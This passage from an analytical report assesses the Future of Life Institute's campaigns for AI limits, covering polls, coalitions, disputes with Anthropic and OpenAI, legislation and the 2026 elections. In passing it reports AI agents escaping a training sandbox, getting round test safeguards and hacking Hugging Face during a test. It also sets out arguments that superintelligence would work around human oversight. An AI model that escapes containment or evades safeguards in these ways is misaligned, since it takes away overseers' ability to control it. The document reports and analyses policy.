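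In *Control Inversion* (2025), published the month after the statement, Aguirre gave a reason to doubt that developers could meet the first condition. He defined meaningful control of an AI system as the ability to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argued that people could have almost no such control over superintelligence, because they would be up against a faster and better strategist and because competition would push companies and states to hand over more and more decisions.

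Aguirre illustrated the difference in speed with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of her company's pace. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Her staff may be entirely loyal, but they cannot wait for her, so they learn to work around her. He concluded that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would leave people with little real control, and that whoever built one would not possess it for long.

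Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, found the analogy "quite persuasive" and wrote that such arguments were "getting harder to rebut". Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, so he had no obvious motive to flatter FLI. But the analogy mostly shows that people would lose control, and a reader who trusted the staff completely might not mind that. Aguirre's case for a ban therefore also depends on how likely alignment is to fail, or on the view that people should govern themselves even if a machine would do it well.

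*Control Inversion* contains no policy proposals. Aguirre allowed that developers might reach a controllable superintelligence by working slowly and with extreme care to extend formally verified systems, whose safety properties they can prove mathematically. That would require a near-complete reversal of how companies work now. On his view, then, a prohibition that sounds conditional would last a very long time.

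### Do 95% of Americans agree?

FLI published a poll alongside the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", in which supporters expected enormous benefits, critics warned of extreme risks, and many researchers thought AI might go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks. Researchers do hold that view, but reading it just before the questions may have made some people more cautious.

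The main result was that 64% opposed anyone developing superhuman AI, either permanently (30%) or until it was proven safe and controllable. The pollsters classed another 16% of answers as ambiguous. A further 16% were willing to let development proceed, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

FLI reported in its press release that only 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". But *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (FLI, 2025) shows that those 5% had chosen "as quickly as possible". People who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes are also fairly content with the status quo, and including them brings the total to 16%.

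Tegmark went further, claiming in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100, which counts the ambiguous, the undecided and the roughly 11% who would leave the matter to business as opponents. The poll supports a claim about nearly two-thirds of Americans, which is already a large majority. It also shows that the statement's second condition, strong public buy-in, was far from met.

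The 73% who favoured "robust regulation" were answering a different question, about "slow, heavily regulated" development, which 12% opposed. An immediate pause until AI was proven safe also got 64%, but regulation "like software" ranked above it. Respondents could support several approaches at once, and many did, so their answers don't show which one they would choose.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a later survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted in June 2026. Most questions set a policy against the strongest objections to it. When made to choose, the voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. FLI's conditional prohibition combines elements of safeguards and a ban, so this result does not contradict FLI's 64% figure, but it suggests that support for regulation is firmer than support for stopping development.

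### A wider coalition and a bigger budget

Some critics thought that even campaigning against superintelligence helped AI companies. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that talk of godlike machines casts the people building them as humanity's reluctant guardians and draws attention away from harms such as the algorithms that dictate an Amazon warehouse worker's movements. He pointed out that America's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest requirements on the largest models.

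The first half of this argument applies better to the companies' executives than to FLI, which wants to forbid them from building the superintelligence that would make them guardians. The second half is harder to dismiss, because governments have limited time for AI. FLI's 2026 programme partly addressed this second point.

In March that year, a coalition including FLI issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which it had drafted in workshops and ratified in New Orleans. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists some of the declaration's 33 principles, including labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. The endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive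 Democrats of America. On the declaration's website they appear beside Pause AI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign to halt the most advanced AI. FLI, which had sought agreement on the Asilomar principles from researchers and executives in 2017, was now organising unions, churches and parents' groups against the executives.

The institute also ran an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The campaign launched in February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million.

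Grants still make up most of FLI's spending, but spending on its other programmes has grown faster. Its audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 report $26.7 million in grants, 58% of the $46.2 million it spent, and $17.6 million for all its other programmes. In 2023, it spent $9.9 million on grants and $5.4 million on other programmes, according to its *2023 financial statement*.

FLI does not report advocacy spending as a separate item. The closest item is marketing and communications, at $5.8 million in 2025, which is less than the ceiling for the 2026 campaign alone. Its other programmes also include spending on staff, events and legal fees, and some of its grants may pay for other groups' advocacy.

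FLI's accounts for 2022 show grants of $372.7 million, far more than in either later year. Most of that was probably a transfer of Vitalik Buterin's gift to a related foundation. In 2025, FLI received $45.2 million, 99% of its income, from the Lightcone Foundation, a non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI says on its *Finances* page that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, and that it takes no money from Big Tech or companies trying to build AGI. It names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among those companies, although Musk paid for FLI's first grants.

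### Recursive self-improvement and Anthropic

By September 2026, FLI was asking for specific laws. In his UN statement, Aguirre called on every country to require AI companies to get a license before they develop or release a system, and to make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. He also wanted countries to halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", and to bar companies from their markets if they could not meet basic safety requirements.

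The halt has a practical advantage over a ban on superintelligence, because a regulator could ask today how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems do, while nobody can inspect a superintelligence before it exists. But it is hard to draw the line between a useful coding assistant and a system that builds its successor, and Aguirre did not draw one.

Four days later, FLI's policy director made a milder proposal in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use*. Brakel (2026) wanted companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had made it safe. He opposed any law shielding the companies from liability and urged governments to invest in hardware verification for a future agreement between China and the United States. Aguirre had written in 2025 that the relevant chips already had the features needed for a first version of his scheme, but Brakel's call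 for investment suggests that a treaty would need better hardware.

In November, FLI turned on Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and declares that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the statement came out the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Tegmark signed it, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

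Aguirre also signed the statement, and FLI published its own case in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). FLI quotes a line there about curbing Anthropic's "political influence" that does not appear in the published statement, but the main charges are similar. Anthropic disclosed in its share-sale filing that its model Claude was writing over 90% of its own code. The company had also dropped earlier promises to pause unsafe development. Tegmark accused it of wearing "two faces", warning in public and racing in private. That is a little unfair, since the filing was public, although FLI also cited a leaked 2023 investor pitch.

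Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is probably coming no matter who builds it, and that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier, where it can study the strongest models and influence its rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and proposed on-site inspectors to test its systems. A company can consistently fear a technology and build it if its participation lowers the danger. FLI replies that Anthropic is speeding up the race, citing a report by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research had nearly doubled the speed of development. The abandoned promises also count against Anthropic, because a willingness to stop was one of the clearest ways a careful leader might differ from a reckless one.

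Aguirre demanded that Anthropic "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and push for laws requiring its competitors to do the same. Anthropic could answer the first demand with Tegmark's 2023 remark that no company can pause alone, since stopping might only hand the lead to a rival. That defence does not apply to the second demand, because a law would bind its rivals too.

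## What effect have its campaigns had on companies, laws and public opinion?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than four months before FLI's pause letter, so almost any change in 2023 has at least two possible causes. The changes of 2026 have even more possible causes, because by then AI agents had broken out of their test environments and company insiders had begun to raise the alarm themselves.

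### Training after the letter

No laboratory announced a pause during the six months FLI had asked for. Google was training Gemini, a model larger than GPT-4, for at least part of that time. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told developers in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, and Google released the largest version in February 2024. Epoch AI estimated that training that version took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times its estimate for GPT-4. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in a popular public ranking of chatbots.

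OpenAI came closest to doing what FLI wanted, though probably for its own reasons. Altman told US senators on 16 May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. A year later, OpenAI said it had recently begun training its next frontier model. But a company that has just finished a very expensive model may need that long anyway to buy chips and improve its methods. OpenAI also never made the public, verifiable commitment that FLI had called for.

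OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It gave this accident, not a campaign, as its reason. It also paused without waiting for its rivals, which Tegmark said in 2023 no company could do. He may still be right about longer pauses, because OpenAI said it had acted "at a real competitive cost".

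### The companies' own calls for limits

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman supported a voluntary slowdown and that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government.

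Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more detailed proposal on 30 November. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

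They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity measures a model's ability more directly than training compute does, but it is hard to use for a limit "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next word worse than even fairly small language models. OpenAI would therefore have to link perplexity to other abilities before anyone could say how far ahead of people a model was. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what an agent will do once it has tools and an internet connection.

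Altman and Brockman's plan is much weaker than FLI's. FLI wants a conditional ban on superintelligence, whereas OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is harsh but understandable. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. FLI did name a limit in 2023, GPT-4, but it also did not say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be.

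OpenAI now says it wants common rules so that cautious laboratories are not left behind, the same argument FLI made in 2023. This may reflect FLI's influence, but OpenAI had already discussed limiting the growth of training compute before the pause letter, in the statement that FLI quoted. Amodei's call came only days after a resignation at his company caused a public uproar.

### Hearings, meetings and the EU's AI Act

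At the end of the six months, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed what had happened since the letter and claimed that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had convened "emergency" meetings, and polls showed widespread concern. All four things did happen, but their timing is little evidence that the letter caused them. In the same release, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

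Marcus was one of three witnesses at the Senate's best-known AI hearing, on 16 May 2023, and Bengio and Russell testified at another in July. The letter had made Marcus, Bengio and Russell more prominent, so FLI deserves some credit for what senators heard. But ChatGPT probably did more than the letter to interest senators in AI. Richard Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. On 4 May, Vice-President Kamala Harris had met the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, the companies behind the new chatbots.

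In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about the largest training runs and computing clusters. This was close to the tracking FLI had requested. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

FLI has a better claim to have influenced the law in Europe, through its lobbying more than its letter. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it assigned duties according to a system's intended purpose. Software for sorting job applications was high-risk, for example, but a model that could sort applications, write poems and do many other things had no single purpose, so most of the rules didn't apply to it. FLI pointed out the gap that year and lobbied to close it. In November 2021 the member states were considering a draft that would have exempted such general-purpose models, but a year later, shortly before ChatGPT came out, they agreed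 to cover them. FLI's lobbying may have contributed to that reversal, which came before the letter. Other campaigners and academics wanted the same change, though, and nobody has separated FLI's effect from theirs.

The European Parliament added further duties in June 2023. Its two lead negotiators had circulated a first version in mid-March, about a week before the date on FLI's letter, so ChatGPT is again the likelier cause. The most direct evidence that the letter affected legislators is a reply that the two negotiators and ten colleagues published in April. They rejected some of FLI's more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they asked for a global summit.

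In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for these models with codes of conduct. FLI opposed the change, and the final compromise kept the duties, with the strictest for the largest models. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act doesn't require them to get a licence or pause development.

The global summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, with FLI among the guests. Tegmark had urged the British government to include every concerned party. China attended and joined the United States, 26 other countries and the EU in signing a non-binding declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had reasons other than FLI's campaign to hold a summit, including wanting to make Britain a centre of AI safety. He had also met Altman, Amodei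 and Hassabis in May, days before all three signed a separate statement from the Center for AI Safety on the risk of extinction.

### State bills and federal pre-emption

FLI's clearest American defeat was the failure of SB 1047, a California bill it backed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made it easier for the state to sue them. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Other groups sponsored both bills, and FLI played a supporting role.

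In 2025 FLI opposed a federal pre-emption provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. This was a big victory for FLI, but many others had also opposed the provision, including 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the move to strike it, was worried about children and Nashville's musicians. That December Trump continued the effort against state AI laws by signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

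### The leaders' call of September 2026

The first signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. FLI wrote in September 2026 that 22 countries had adopted the document, which it described as a declaration that AI must stay under human control, slightly miscounting the countries. By 25 September the number of countries had grown to 26, without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

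The signatories called on companies to write safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. They set no deadline or penalty and did not propose a pause or a ban. The companies would write the protocols that made the tests "mandatory", and no signatory promised a law to enforce them.

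Brakel, FLI's policy director, called the proposed institution and the companies' offer of on-site inspectors "excellent first steps" but wanted binding oversight. He said heads of state were recognising for the first time that companies could not manage the risks of AI alone. He overstated how new this was, since European governments had already acted on the same view when they passed the AI Act.

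FLI did not claim to have caused the call, and the available evidence suggests other causes. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Støre had been contacting other leaders after warnings from inside the industry, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. The call refers to AI systems that had got round their test safeguards and into real-world systems. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test by OpenAI. FLI can take some indirect credit, because the signatories also cited warnings by "leading scientists", and FLI had spent a decade helping such scientists issue joint warnings.

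Trump told the UN that the US "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). But by mid-October his new Super Intelligence Force had ordered a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026).

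### What repeated polls can tell

FLI's own 2025 poll was a single survey, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. For years, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
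| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Almost the whole rise took place between December 2022 and August 2023. The pause letter came out in that period, but ChatGPT also spread to many millions of users and received heavy news coverage. The next two years of campaigning by FLI and others produced no further rise. The survey question is about AI in daily life, so people may have been thinking of their jobs or fake videos rather than superintelligence.

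In a Monmouth University poll in January 2023, two months before FLI's letter, 55% of Americans were worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. The letter cannot have started that worry, though FLI's earlier work and Musk's many warnings may have helped spread it.

In September 2026 public attention jumped again. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the surge to Coxon's post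 and to the chief executives' calls for a slowdown that followed it. FLI had been making similar accusations for years, but Coxon had seen the work from inside both companies.

### Who won the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and took a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In *The pro-human movement is winning* (2026), Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, attributed the result partly to his own cause. He wrote that voters in "ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money.

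Some evidence suggests that AI influenced the elections. Voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, and Tomorrow Together, a political fund that backs AI regulation, won all six races in which it spent money. In one poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more people named government corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war, and concludes that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. Respondents could name several factors, so the 56% does not mean that AI changed their vote. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this was not "the AI election" and that AI decided only certain local races and ballot measures.

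The Democrats won almost everywhere, which makes most of their candidates' positions look popular, but the Democratic candidates who supported AI regulation would have done well anyway. People who voted against a data centre may also have been voting about electricity bills or noise. FLI did spend money on persuasion, budgeting up to $8 million for a campaign in five states. In one of them, Michigan, the Democratic Senate nominee, Abdul El-Sayed, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and recursive self-improvement, which is very close to FLI's position. But he did so a month after Coxon's resignation, so the timing alone does not show how much the campaign or the resignation influenced him.

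The election may matter more for the legislation that follows. Hashim forecasts that Congress will pass a law in early 2027 with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and with narrower pre-emption of state laws. Approval before release would be a large part of the licensing that FLI wants, but Trump would have to sign the bill.

### Distraction and backlash

Critics have argued since 2023 that FLI's warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They were still more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

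The critics' case is stronger for governments, which have less time than newspaper readers. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained that the organisers had shut out the people most affected by AI and had concentrated on remote dangers. Governments still continued to work on present harms. The AI Act includes rules on hiring software and police use of face recognition, and in October 2026 eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

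It is harder to show that FLI provoked the industry into lobbying. Technology companies were already lobbying against EU rules for general-purpose AI before the pause letter. Leading the Future, a political fund created to discourage AI regulation, started in August 2025, two months before FLI's superintelligence statement, with more than $100 million from Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. By mid-October 2026 the fund had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. State legislation therefore seems more likely than FLI's open letters to have triggered the industry's lobbying, although FLI had helped build support for such laws.

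Bores lost his primary, but the winner also endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after protests by OpenAI staff, and the fund reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Hashim and Irwin blame the fund's troubles mainly on the rogue AI incidents and the public reaction to them. They add that people worried about AI safety, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, spent more to oppose it than its founders expected.
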